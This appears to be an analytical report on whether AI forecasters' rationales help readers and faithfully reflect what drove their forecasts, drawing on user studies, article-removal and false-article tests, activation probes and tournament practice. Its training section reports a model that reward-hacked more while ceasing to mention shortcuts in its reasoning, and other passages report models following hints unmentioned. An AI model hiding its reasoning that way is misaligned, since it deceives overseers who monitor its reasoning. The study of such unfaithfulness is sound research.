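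Readers' opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to its value. Participants said 83% of the time that one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for traces. Yet the one-sided explanations came from a model that had played no part in producing the answers. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their verdicts were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their verdicts were correct. Perhaps they noticed that the reasoning was confused and had good reason to doubt the answer.

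The main weakness of two-sided explanations is that a model can argue against any answer. In one example, the AI had correctly solved an integral, and the case against its answer listed mistakes people might make in such a problem, like forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any in the solution. Such objections make a reader more cautious about every answer. They help her tell right answers from wrong ones only if the objections to wrong answers are noticeably stronger.

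### Explanations that a reader can check

On some tasks, explanations clearly help people judge an AI's answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers chose questions so that six of the ten AI answers were right. The table shows how often people followed the AI when it was right, and how often they found the right answer themselves when the AI was wrong.

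| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People with the AI's explanations followed more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy is large and highly significant. People with explanations still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

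Explanations did not have this effect on visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing picture in a pattern. In one experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was text for some puzzles and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI for others. Participants' accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

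The difference probably arises because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find an invalid step in an explanation by checking it against the passage. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check, so people may judge it by how sensible it sounds. If this is right, an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones mainly by making the answers easier to check.

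Sources can help in the same way. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, including wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation could also reduce reliance on wrong answers, presumably because readers who notice two conflicting statements know that at least one is false.

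*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a related pattern. People who trusted the AI more used its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence more trusted it less. These are correlations, and the one for explanations was small (*r* = .26). People may look at the evidence because they already distrust the AI, rather than come to distrust it because of what they find.

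Sources would be most useful for detecting invented facts, old news and misread resolution rules, any of which can ruin a forecast. But checking them takes effort, and few readers would open all 212 links that came with the forecast about colds.

### When the explanation is all the reader has

Readers who cannot check an answer tend to overrate it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three language models to exam and trivia questions. Participants read each model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers measured from the probabilities it assigned internally to possible answers.

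People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better, much as raters in Good Judgment's tournament favored long rationales. The models' internal confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the readers did, so the models' ordinary explanations did not convey all the useful information they had.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began by expressing low, medium or high confidence. When the expressed confidence matched the model's internal confidence, readers became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement came from telling readers the model's confidence, rather than from giving them more reasons.

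An AI forecaster already states its confidence as a probability, which may provide much of this benefit without any rationale. But the probability has to be trustworthy. If a system assigns 90% to events that happen 70% of the time, wording that matches the 90% will mislead readers as much as the number does. On the LSAT questions, probabilities improved neither people's overall accuracy nor their agreement with right answers.

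In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested how much readers can learn from an explanation written to mislead them. The 205 participants rated how much they trusted answers to 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, business and mathematics. Ten answers were right and came with honest explanations, while the other thirty were wrong and came with explanations that a language model had written to defend them.

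In about 65% of cases, people said they had based their trust mainly on the explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, their trust in those cases averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When people said they had relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. People chose what to rely on and probably used their own knowledge on subjects they knew well, but the contrast is still large.

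The researchers had discarded the least convincing explanations beforehand and measured trust rather than decisions, so the result describes a bad case rather than an average one. But something similar can happen without anyone intending to mislead readers, because a model that has settled on a wrong answer and then has to justify it will also defend that answer. Prior knowledge protected readers in this experiment, but people often consult an AI forecaster because they know little about the subject.

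### From right answers to probabilities

The experiments on exams and quizzes probably overstate how well people could judge an AI forecaster from its reasons. A wrong answer to a logic question usually comes with a mistake in the reasoning that a good reader can find. But a forecast can turn out wrong even if its rationale contains no mistake, since an event correctly given an 80% chance will still fail to happen one time in five. A forecast can also be bad even if every sentence in its rationale is true, because the AI may have weighed the facts badly, and a rationale seldom shows how it weighed them.

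Users of forecasts would also learn less from experience than people taking a quiz. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people who remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice 61% of the time afterwards, down from 73% before. They could learn that Claude was unreliable because they knew the answer. A user of forecasts seldom gets such a clear signal, because a single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong.

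Two-sided explanations would also need some adjustment for forecasts. For a forecast of 7%, they would have to argue both that 7% is too low and that it is too high. None of these experiments tested explanations of that kind. Many AI forecasters already describe how an event might happen and how it might not, as Metaculus instructs its own bots to do. But reasons why colds might become half as common don't cast doubt on a forecast of 7%, which already allows for that possibility.

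People who read a probability usually move part of the way toward it instead of accepting or rejecting it outright, which also changes how to test whether an explanation is useful. Suppose a user would forecast 40% on her own and an AI forecasts 70%. The AI's figure is exactly right in half of such cases, and hers is exactly right in the other half. The table shows what happens if she always moves halfway, and how two kinds of rationale might change that. The last column shows how far her expected Brier score exceeds the best possible, on average.

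| Effect of the rationale | Her forecast when the AI is right | Her forecast when she was right | Added to Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale: she moves halfway | 55% | 55% | 0.0225 |
| Persuasive: she always moves three quarters of the way | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.0281 |
| Useful: three quarters when the AI is right, one quarter when it is not | 62.5% | 47.5% | 0.0056 |

The persuasive rationale makes her forecasts worse here because the AI is no better than she is. If the AI were right in 80% of these cases, the persuasive rationale would reduce the added error to 0.0146. The experiments with exam questions suggest that explanations often move people further, but it is unclear whether they would move people further toward good forecasts than toward bad ones.

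No published trial appears to have settled this by randomly giving people an AI forecaster's probability with or without its rationale and scoring their forecasts of real events. Schoenegger and colleagues varied which AI, if any, people could consult, and so did Ming. Liu and colleagues varied which answer the AI argued for. The experiments that isolated the effect of explanations used questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

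A trial could combine the two designs. Researchers could show people forecasts from a good AI system and a deliberately bad one, with rationales for some people and without them for others. If rationales help people tell good forecasts from bad ones, they should move people more toward the good system's forecasts than toward the bad system's, whereas if they only persuade, they should move people equally toward both. Researchers could measure these shifts immediately, as long as they had other evidence about which system was better.

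Showing that the rationales made people's own forecasts more accurate would take many more questions. In the table, the useful rationale improves the expected Brier score by 0.017, but the improvement on any one question varies by luck, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Researchers would need about 140 unrelated questions for an 80% chance of detecting even this large effect at the usual 5% level. Schoenegger and colleagues had six questions, and Liu and colleagues had 18. Recruiting more people would not make up for having so few questions, because everyone who answers a question faces the same outcome.

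## Do an AI forecaster's stated reasons match what moved its forecast?

An argument can be good without being the one that produced the forecast. For example, an AI forecaster might see a market price of 90% for an interest rate cut, settle on 91% because of it, and then write that hiring has slowed and that most voting members favor a cut. If both facts are true, the rationale is sound, but it is unfaithful because the forecast came from the market price. A rationale can also be faithful but unsound, for example if a forecaster writes that the Fed tends to cut rates around a full moon and really did rely on that.

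The first rationale is still useful to someone who only wants to know why a cut is likely. But because it is unfaithful, it would mislead a user who wants to know when the forecast will change. She would expect the forecast to fall if hiring recovered, but it would fall only if the price did. It would also lead an aggregator to count the forecast as new evidence about hiring, when the forecast only repeats a price she already has.

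Even a careful reader can't tell from a rationale alone whether it matches what moved the forecast. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows only that the model can write plausible rationales. Human explanations have the same problem. When experimenters secretly manipulated the outcome of a choice, participants still gave convincing reasons for it.

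With a language model, though, researchers can change one piece of information it reads, run it again and compare the forecasts. If the forecast changes, that information mattered, and a faithful rationale should reflect it. In early tests of this kind, researchers planted cues to the answer in the question. According to the summary in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), models often followed the cues without mentioning them in their reasoning, and newer reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them. These tests differ from ordinary forecasting, where forecasters work mostly from news rather than planted hints.

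### Removing one article at a time

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used news articles to run such a test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model that the company Eternis trained for forecasting. Each question asked for a short answer, such as the stadium that would host a soccer match, and came with an average of between three and four articles. The model wrote its reasoning, then an answer, then the probability that its own answer was right.

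The articles seemed to matter a great deal. The model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and on 26% to 33% when they did not. However, questions whose answers are already in the news are probably easier.

For each of 354 questions, the test went as follows:

1. Run the model three times with all the articles and average the three probabilities.
2. Remove one article, renumber the rest, and run the model three more times.
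3. Take the difference between the two averages as the change in the forecast, and count it as clear if it exceeds 5 percentage points.
4. Measure how similar the three original reasoning traces are to one another, and how similar they are to the traces written without the article. If the second figure is lower, the reasoning changed by more than its usual variation.

Similarity here is the average of two scores, one for shared words and one for matching sequences of characters. If the original traces have a similarity of 0.50 to one another and 0.42 to the new ones, the reasoning changed by 0.08. If their similarity to the new ones is 0.51, the reasoning counts as unchanged.

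The forecast clearly moved in 460 of 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it usually varies. Larger changes in the forecast were only weakly associated with larger changes in the text, with a rank correlation of 0.215 (it would be 1 if the two always rose together and 0 if they were unrelated).

If all 107 cases are genuine, a reader of the original rationale often could not have learned that the article mattered. But some may be chance, because the model's stated probability varies between runs even when the articles stay the same. If the standard deviation is 6.6 points, two averages of three runs will differ by more than 5 points 35% of the time with no article removed, which matches the observed rate of 460 in 1,303. In the cases due to chance, the article had no effect for the rationale to mention. Only 214 of the 460 movements would need to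 be chance to produce all 107 cases, because when removing an article has no real effect, the text should change by more or less than its usual variation about equally often.

The measure of text change can also err in the other direction. The traces from before and after an article is removed may differ in dozens of words, some of them because "Article 3" has become "Article 2", even if the original trace never indicated that the removed article was important. Conversely, losing one decisive sentence may hardly affect a long trace's similarity score. The true rate of hidden influence could therefore be well above or below 23%.

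### Inserting a false article

Sarfati and colleagues also tried the reverse. They had Claude Sonnet write one misleading article for each of 489 questions and added it to the real ones. Claude Sonnet also judged whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned the false article and how the forecaster assessed it.

| | Reasoning mentioned the article | Reasoning did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast followed the article | 81.2% | 2.5% |
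| Forecast did not follow it | 14.7% | 1.6% |

The model followed the false article on 409 questions. On all but 12 of them, at least one of its three runs mentioned the article. A user normally sees only one run, though, and 46 of the 1,227 individual runs on those 409 questions (3.8%) did not mention it.

This rate differs sharply from the removal test's, but Sarfati and colleagues warn that the two have different denominators and are not directly comparable. The methods also differ, since one test compared wording and the other asked a judge whether the text mentioned a particular article. There may also be a real difference, because an article written to point to a wrong answer is probably the most conspicuous thing in the prompt, so any discussion of the evidence will mention it. A real article that only confirms two others could add 6 points of confidence without giving the model anything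 new to write about.

Mentioning the false article did not improve the forecasts. The model treated nearly any plausible article as strong evidence, and its reasoning described this accurately. Such a faithful rationale could help readers who looked up the article and found that it was false, but it would mislead anyone who trusted the model to have judged its sources.

### Probes

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. The activations carry whatever the model has extracted from the text so far. Sarfati and colleagues ran a forecasting model on many questions with known outcomes and recorded its activations. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to use those activations to estimate the probability that the model's answer was right. Training the probes did not change the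 forecaster.

The simplest kind averages the activations over the whole text, which gives one list of numbers **x**, and computes

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*,

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and a standard formula turns the score into a probability. The kind they preferred, a covariance probe, also uses the way pairs of features rise and fall together over the text. They tried all 36 layers and chose the 21st.

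They compared the probe with the model's stated probability using expected calibration error. This is calculated by grouping forecasts by probability, finding the gap between each group's average probability and its share of right answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 58% right, the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06.

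On 302 test questions with ten runs each, the error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probability. The model was badly overconfident when it stated high probabilities. Answers it gave about 93% were right 70% of the time, and answers it gave about 75% were right only 44% of the time. The probe also had the lower error on news and sports questions unlike those in training. On two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI, probes reduced the error from 0.287 to 0.054 and from 0.255 to 0.102.

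However, the probe was no better than the stated probability at telling the forecaster's right answers from its wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the probe gave the right one higher confidence 75.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the model's stated probability. A developer who knows that the model has been right 70% of the time when its stated probability was 93% can replace 93% with 70%, without access to activations. Sarfati and colleagues did compare a probe with this kind of correction in a separate experiment on mathematics problems. For a model already trained to state its confidence well, the corrected figures had an error of 0.125 and the probe's had 0.143, although the probe was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

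They conclude that the forecaster's overconfidence comes more from poor reporting of what it knows about itself than from a lack of self-knowledge. The main forecasting result doesn't establish this, because the probe learned from thousands of outcomes how confidence should relate to accuracy. Its good calibration may come from that training rather than from the model's self-knowledge.

### Can a probe detect hidden influence?

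A more relevant test of faithfulness is whether the probe's estimate moved when the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. Sarfati and colleagues pooled 1,792 cases in which an article was removed or inserted. The size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the change in the forecast, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 removal cases where the written reasoning had not changed, they moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probe's estimate moved by 6.5 points on average in those cases, compared with 8.8 points in cases where the forecast changed by a similar amount and the reasoning visibly changed.

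Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector and contrast its 0.565 with the 0.215 for the text. This comparison somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because the 0.215 comes from article removals alone, while the 0.565 includes the false articles, which usually had an obvious effect. A probe for confidence is also likely to follow stated confidence, whatever made it change. If random variation between runs moved the forecast, the probe's estimate would probably move too.

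The name also overstates what the probe can do. The probe gives a single probability that the answer is right. It can't identify the article responsible or distinguish a reason the model left out on purpose from one it had no way to report. To measure a shift, someone must run the forecaster with and without the article, which shows directly whether the stated probability changed. The probe adds evidence that the change was already present in the activations and did not arise only when the model wrote down a number. Outsiders can't use the probe unless the developer shares those activations.

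### Answering without reasoning

If a model gives the same answer with or without writing out its reasoning, the reasoning probably did little to produce that answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested this with a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the question, which forced the model to answer at once, and compared that answer with the one it usually gave after reasoning freely.

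| Questions | Same answer with and without reasoning | Rank correlation of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera news, late 2025 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera news, early 2026 | 56% | 0.78 |

The average confidence on each question was also nearly the same in both conditions. Similarly, the probes in the smaller model could use activations from the end of the prompt, before the first word of reasoning, to distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as they did later.

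Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main test set. It mostly increased the model's confidence in its initial answer. When that answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Usually the right answer had not been among the model's candidates.

A developer who only wants the answers can use this result to save money. Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier to identify questions where the model's immediate answer was good enough. This cut the text the model generated by 30 to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

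The result means that much of the reasoning resembles a post-hoc explanation, even though it comes before the answer. The reasoning could still be accurate. The model may have favored a stadium because the second article named it, before writing anything, and then correctly cited that article. Such a rationale could fail the forced-answering test, which checks whether the text helped produce the answer, and still pass the test of removing articles, which checks whether the text describes what did produce it.

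The answers also weren't all fixed in advance. A third of those on the main test set differed, as did almost half of those on the newest questions. Some of these differences are random, because the models often give different answers to the same question even when they reason each time.

### Limits of these experiments

The best AI forecasters at the end of 2026 are much stronger than either Eternis model. Unlike those models, they run their own searches, often in several rounds, and what they write after one search affects what they look for next. A system's forecast about colds can't be fixed before it reads any of the 212 sources. Forced answering would remove the searches along with the reasoning, so it could not measure how much the reasoning contributed. In Metaculus's comparison of eight models, more reasoning effort always helped, which also suggests that the Eternis model's small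 gain is not typical.

Larger models may still leave influences out of their stated reasoning. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) cites research showing that faithfulness does not reliably improve as models become larger or more capable. Some new models may also do more of their work without writing it down, so their reasoning traces could record less of the process. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequential reasoning.

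The people who ran these tests also have an interest in the results. Eternis built the forecaster. Goodfire, the coauthors' company, develops tools for examining the inside of models, so it benefits if probes are more reliable than written reasoning. Goodfire's AI research platform ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed and edited the results. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but an independent group should repeat the experiments with more runs per question and a better measure of whether the reasoning reports an article's influence.

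Researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness to use instead. They have built tasks in which they know what a faithful explanation would contain, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that these definitions of faithfulness are specific to those tasks. Training a model to improve on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on others.

### Training on how the reasoning looks

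A developer who finds objectionable reasoning in a model's traces may want to penalize it in training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google did this by accident. The model sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. A penalty for these shortcuts was also being applied to the model's written reasoning, which Google had not intended.

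Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have thought it was taking fewer shortcuts when it was taking more.

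This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused it to stop mentioning them in the first run. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

If a developer penalized an AI forecaster for rationales that rely on a betting market, the model could keep using the market price and stop mentioning it. A human forecaster might do the same if admitting it reduced her pay or the weight given to her forecasts. Rewarding only accurate probabilities would give the model no direct incentive to change its rationales, but it wouldn't make them match what moved the forecast either.

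### Checks on a published forecast

Most users cannot remove articles from an AI forecaster's prompt or examine its activations, but they can still test parts of a rationale, starting with its sources. For the forecast about colds, which has 212 links, a reader could check 20 at random. If a tenth of the links don't support the claims they are cited for, that sample will include at least one bad link almost 90% of the time.

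Search logs, when developers publish them, can also help readers check a rationale. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a benchmark of AI forecasts of soccer matches, recorded a search in 84.5% of the forecasts for which models were allowed to search, with rates for individual models ranging from 48.4% to 100%. If a rationale refers to that morning's injury news but the log contains no search, the reader has reason to doubt it. The benchmark also labeled 1,456 rationales by what they mentioned, such as injuries or betting odds, with the caveat that a mention does not establish that the model used the information. Correct citations don't establish this either. The articles that influenced the Eternis model without acknowledgment could all have passed a source check, and a system can copy a forecast from a market and then look up excellent sources for it.

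Another check is whether the rationale fits the forecast it accompanies. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate this fit from 1 to 5 for forecasts in Prophet Arena, their benchmark of prediction market questions. GPT-5 averaged 3.97, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.67 and Llama 4 Scout 2.37. People also rated 170 of the forecasts, and their ratings differed from the language model's ratings by less than half a point on average. That is close enough to distinguish Llama from GPT-5, but perhaps not Gemini from GPT-5.

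If the stated reasons fit the forecast poorly, something else probably determined the number. In human tournaments, a poor fit also went with lower accuracy. A good fit is much weaker evidence that the reasons determined the number, because a model explaining its forecast afterwards will normally write an explanation that fits. The check is also loose, since the same reasons can suit quite different probabilities, as they did in the forecast about colds.

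### Asking related questions

Some sets of questions have answers that must obey the rules of probability, so a reader can find errors before anyone knows the outcomes. If Bitcoin ends the year above $220,000, it must also end above $200,000, so the second event cannot be less likely than the first. Yang and colleagues call a series of such events a logical chain. For a chain of *T* events, ordered so that each one implies the next, the score is

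number of neighboring pairs in the right order ÷ (*T* − 1).

For instance, a system might give these probabilities for Bitcoin's price:

| Bitcoin above | Probability |
|---|---|
| $240,000 | 10% |
| $220,000 | 15% |
| $200,000 | 12% |
| $180,000 | 30% |

The first and third pairs are in order and the second is not, so the score is 2/3. A question with several chains gets the average of their scores. The size of a mistake doesn't affect the score, so 15% followed by 14.9% lowers it as much as 15% followed by 2%. A system that answers 50% every time also gets a perfect score.

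Yang and colleagues found that most models they tested already handled such structures well. A stricter check uses conditional probabilities. If a system gives a party a 40% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of cutting taxes if it wins, it should give a 20% chance that the party wins and cuts taxes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), results on checks like this tracked forecasters' Brier scores more closely than results on other consistency checks did. However, the researchers tested only a few forecasters, and some of the other checks were hardly related to accuracy.

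Coherent answers are therefore a modest sign of a good forecaster, but weaker evidence that its stated reasons are faithful, because the checks use only the numbers. A system that copies prices from a well-run market will be coherent, since traders profit from correcting contradictions, but it could still attribute its forecasts to something else in its rationales. Incoherent answers don't prove that the reasons are unfaithful either, because two runs may contradict each other by chance. A careful tester would ask each question several times and compare the averages.

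### Predicting how the forecast would change

A more direct check is to use the rationale to predict what the system will do. One of the four reasons given for the 7% forecast about colds was that the United States does not count colds well enough to verify that they had halved. A reader could ask the system the same question again, but with a panel of experts deciding the outcome. If the counting problem lowered the original forecast, the new one should be higher. If it stays at 7%, either that reason did not affect the forecast or the system treated the panel as having the same difficulty. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) similarly examines whether an explanation is connected to the structure of the model's behavior as well as being plausible.

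Levy and colleagues measured how well readers can make such predictions, though for fact-checking, logic and mathematics problems rather than forecasts. They ran a reasoning model ten times on each problem and ten times on each version with one part missing. They then gave other models a single reasoning trace from the original problem and had them predict which missing parts would change the answer, and how often the reasoning model would repeat its answer to the unchanged problem. The table gives rank correlations between predictions and results for Qwen3.5-2B.

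| Reader | Effect of removing parts | Repeating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.417 | 0.224 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.522 | 0.267 |
| Model trained on such traces | 0.653 | 0.740 |

Even very capable readers got only a rough idea of the model's behavior from its reasoning. They were particularly bad at judging whether it would give the same answer again, which is close to judging how sure it was. Claude did much better (0.768) in another test, where it had to predict whether a model would have answered differently without an explicit hint. Claude could see the hint in the prompt, which may have made the hint's influence easier to guess.

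A trained reader did better, but not always because of the reasoning. Levy and colleagues trained some readers for their main model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on only the problem and the answer, without the reasoning text. The correlation for repeated answers fell from 0.568 to 0.316, so the reasoning helped there. Levy and colleagues write that removing the reasoning hurt both tasks substantially, but the correlation for the effect of removing parts, the task closest to faithfulness, hardly fell, from 0.723 to 0.714.

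Anyone who uses this check on a forecaster should therefore compare two groups of readers. Both groups would see the question and the forecast, but only one would see the rationale. Each would then predict the forecaster's answers to altered versions of the question. Most people would guess, even without reading the rationale, that a successful vaccine trial raises the chance of fewer colds. Correct predictions therefore count in the rationale's favor only if the group without it makes them less often.

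The market price would be a good input to alter. In an experiment on 100 events, Yang and colleagues found that models given only market data forecast almost as accurately as models given market data and news. Their forecasts usually stayed close to the price, though most were less extreme. If a tester changes the price in the prompt from 90% to 60%, and the forecast drops by 25 points while the rationale still mentions only hiring and speeches, the rationale has left out the price's influence. This test requires control over what the system reads, and a commercial system that runs its own searches will find the real price. At $8 a run, running the original question about colds and one altered version ten times each would also cost $160.

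### Waiting for the forecast to change

Some rationales imply how the system's forecast would change with new information, such as by stating that a weak jobs report would make a rate cut much more likely. A user can wait for the report and check whether the forecast changes that way. The test is more precise if she asks for conditional forecasts beforehand. Suppose the system gives an 80% chance of a cut, a 40% chance of a weak report, a 95% chance of a cut if the report is weak and a 70% chance if it is strong. These figures are coherent, since 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. If the report is weak and the new forecast is 82% rather than 95%, the system has not updated as its conditional forecast implied.

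This check needs no access to the system beyond its published forecasts, and it tests reasons on real news. It is slow, though, and other events can affect the forecast in the meantime. A forecast may stay at 82% after a weak report because inflation rose the same week, or reach 95% because the market price did. If the system can read its earlier rationale, it may make the update described there just to be consistent, whatever produced the original number. If the developer has replaced the underlying model since the first forecast, a failure to make that update is little evidence of why the old model gave 80%.

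## Current practice and the arguments over a requirement

These checks are impossible if the developer deletes the rationale or never shows it to anyone. Currently, whether outsiders can see it depends on who runs the AI forecaster and who asked for the forecast.

### Tournament bots

When Metaculus opened its first series of tournaments for AI forecasters in 2024, a bot's forecast counted only if the bot also posted its reasons as a comment on the question. Metaculus did not score these comments, and it hid them from other competitors until the question closed, usually after 24 hours. It then made them public. The organizers wanted to understand how the bots reasoned without putting off companies by making them reveal their prompts and designs. As a compromise, they asked for the comments and either the code or a description of how the bot worked.

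Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, which offered $58,000 in prizes, kept the requirement. Bot makers also had to let Metaculus inspect their code.

These rules set no standard for the comments, so one vague sentence would apparently satisfy them. The rules also produce more text than anyone is likely to read. Metaculus asks 300 to 500 questions a season, and 274 bots took part in the summer of 2026. If each bot answered only 300 questions, the bots would leave more than 82,000 comments.

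The comments stay hidden until a question closes, so bots cannot use one another's reasons. The comments are mainly useful afterwards, to researchers and anyone investigating a bot, which makes the rule more like a record-keeping requirement than a requirement to explain forecasts to users.

### Rationales beside expert forecasts

Bright Line Watch used AI rationales in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). In December 2025, the group started a forecasting tournament on Metaculus with 39 questions about possible threats to American democracy, each with one version for 2025–2026 and another for 2027–2028. In June and July 2026, AI forecasters from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch answered the open questions and gave a rationale with each forecast. A panel of 568 political scientists answered six of the questions in July. Because of time constraints, Bright Line Watch did not ask them for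 reasons.

Preseen's rationales averaged 1,513 words, FutureSearch's 404 and Mantic's 220. Preseen often described several scenarios and weighted them by probability, or built a statistical model. The systems also differed in which past cases they used as relevant comparisons. For example, to estimate how likely the Justice Department is to prosecute a leading opponent of the president, a forecaster could count such cases since Watergate or only those since 2025.

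The political scientists' forecasts were fairly close to those of the AI systems and the Metaculus crowd on four of the six questions they were asked. They disagreed most clearly with the AI systems on whether at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the 2026 elections. The political scientists gave this 14%, the Metaculus crowd 17%, and the AI systems 26%, 37% and 42%. On whether an official would direct federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028, the political scientists and the AI systems all gave at most 24%, while the Metaculus crowd gave 45%.

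Bright Line Watch corrected the experts' figures because experts in earlier surveys had been too pessimistic. It adjusted the new forecasts to match how often such events had actually happened, which it could do without knowing anyone's reasons.

The AI rationales were most useful when the systems' forecasts for 2025–2026 differed from the Metaculus crowd's. On several questions, at least one system gave a high probability on the premise that the event had already happened.

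| Event in 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senior military leader joins an election campaign or takes a civilian executive post | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Resolved Yes |
| A cabinet agency gives a firm a $100 million benefit after a $1 million payment to a group linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Resolved Yes |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Left open |
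| The Justice Department announces an investigation or prosecution of a leading opponent | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Left open |
| The administration alters or delays a major economic statistic | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Left open |
| An official directs law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Left open |

On the first question, Preseen and FutureSearch pointed out that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for the House of Representatives less than six months after leaving active duty, which met the question's criteria. Mantic's rationale did not mention her, so a reader who knew about Lacore could tell that Mantic had missed the decisive fact when it forecast 24%. On the second question, FutureSearch cited a contract that the Department of Homeland Security had awarded to GEO Group without competition, after the company gave $1 million to a political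 committee linked to President Trump. Metaculus resolved both questions as Yes.

The last four claims did not persuade Bright Line Watch, which saw too little evidence to recommend a resolution. The first and third rows show why it needed the rationales, since nobody could have told the two cases apart using only the probabilities. In both rows, two forecasts are low and two are much higher, with a mean of 57.5% in the first and 42% in the third. Yet the right answer to the first question was Yes, while Bright Line Watch's reading of the third favors the low figures.

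The rationales also exposed a badly written question about whether federal agencies would approve a large merger after a payment to a group linked to the president. Preseen and FutureSearch cited past cases such as Capital One's purchase of Discover. When Metaculus considered these cases, it found that the question misstated the agencies' roles and depended on nonpublic information, so it annulled the question.

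Another error appeared when Bright Line Watch asked forecasters to assume that an event had happened and estimate what would follow. One of FutureSearch's rationales shows explicitly that it did not make the assumption. This mistake can distort a forecast badly. If an investigation has a 50% chance of happening and would lead to charges 60% of the time, a forecaster who ignores the assumption answers 30% instead of 60%. Anyone who then multiplies by 50% gets 15% for the overall chance of charges, when the right figure is 30%. Bright Line Watch suspects that some of the political scientists made the same mistake, but it cannot check because they gave no reasons.

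For 2027–2028, no forecaster could claim that an event had already happened, and the median AI forecast had a correlation of 0.88 with the Metaculus crowd, up from 0.30 for 2025–2026. Part of the increase came from questions about events that had already occurred once and that everyone expected to recur. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.65.

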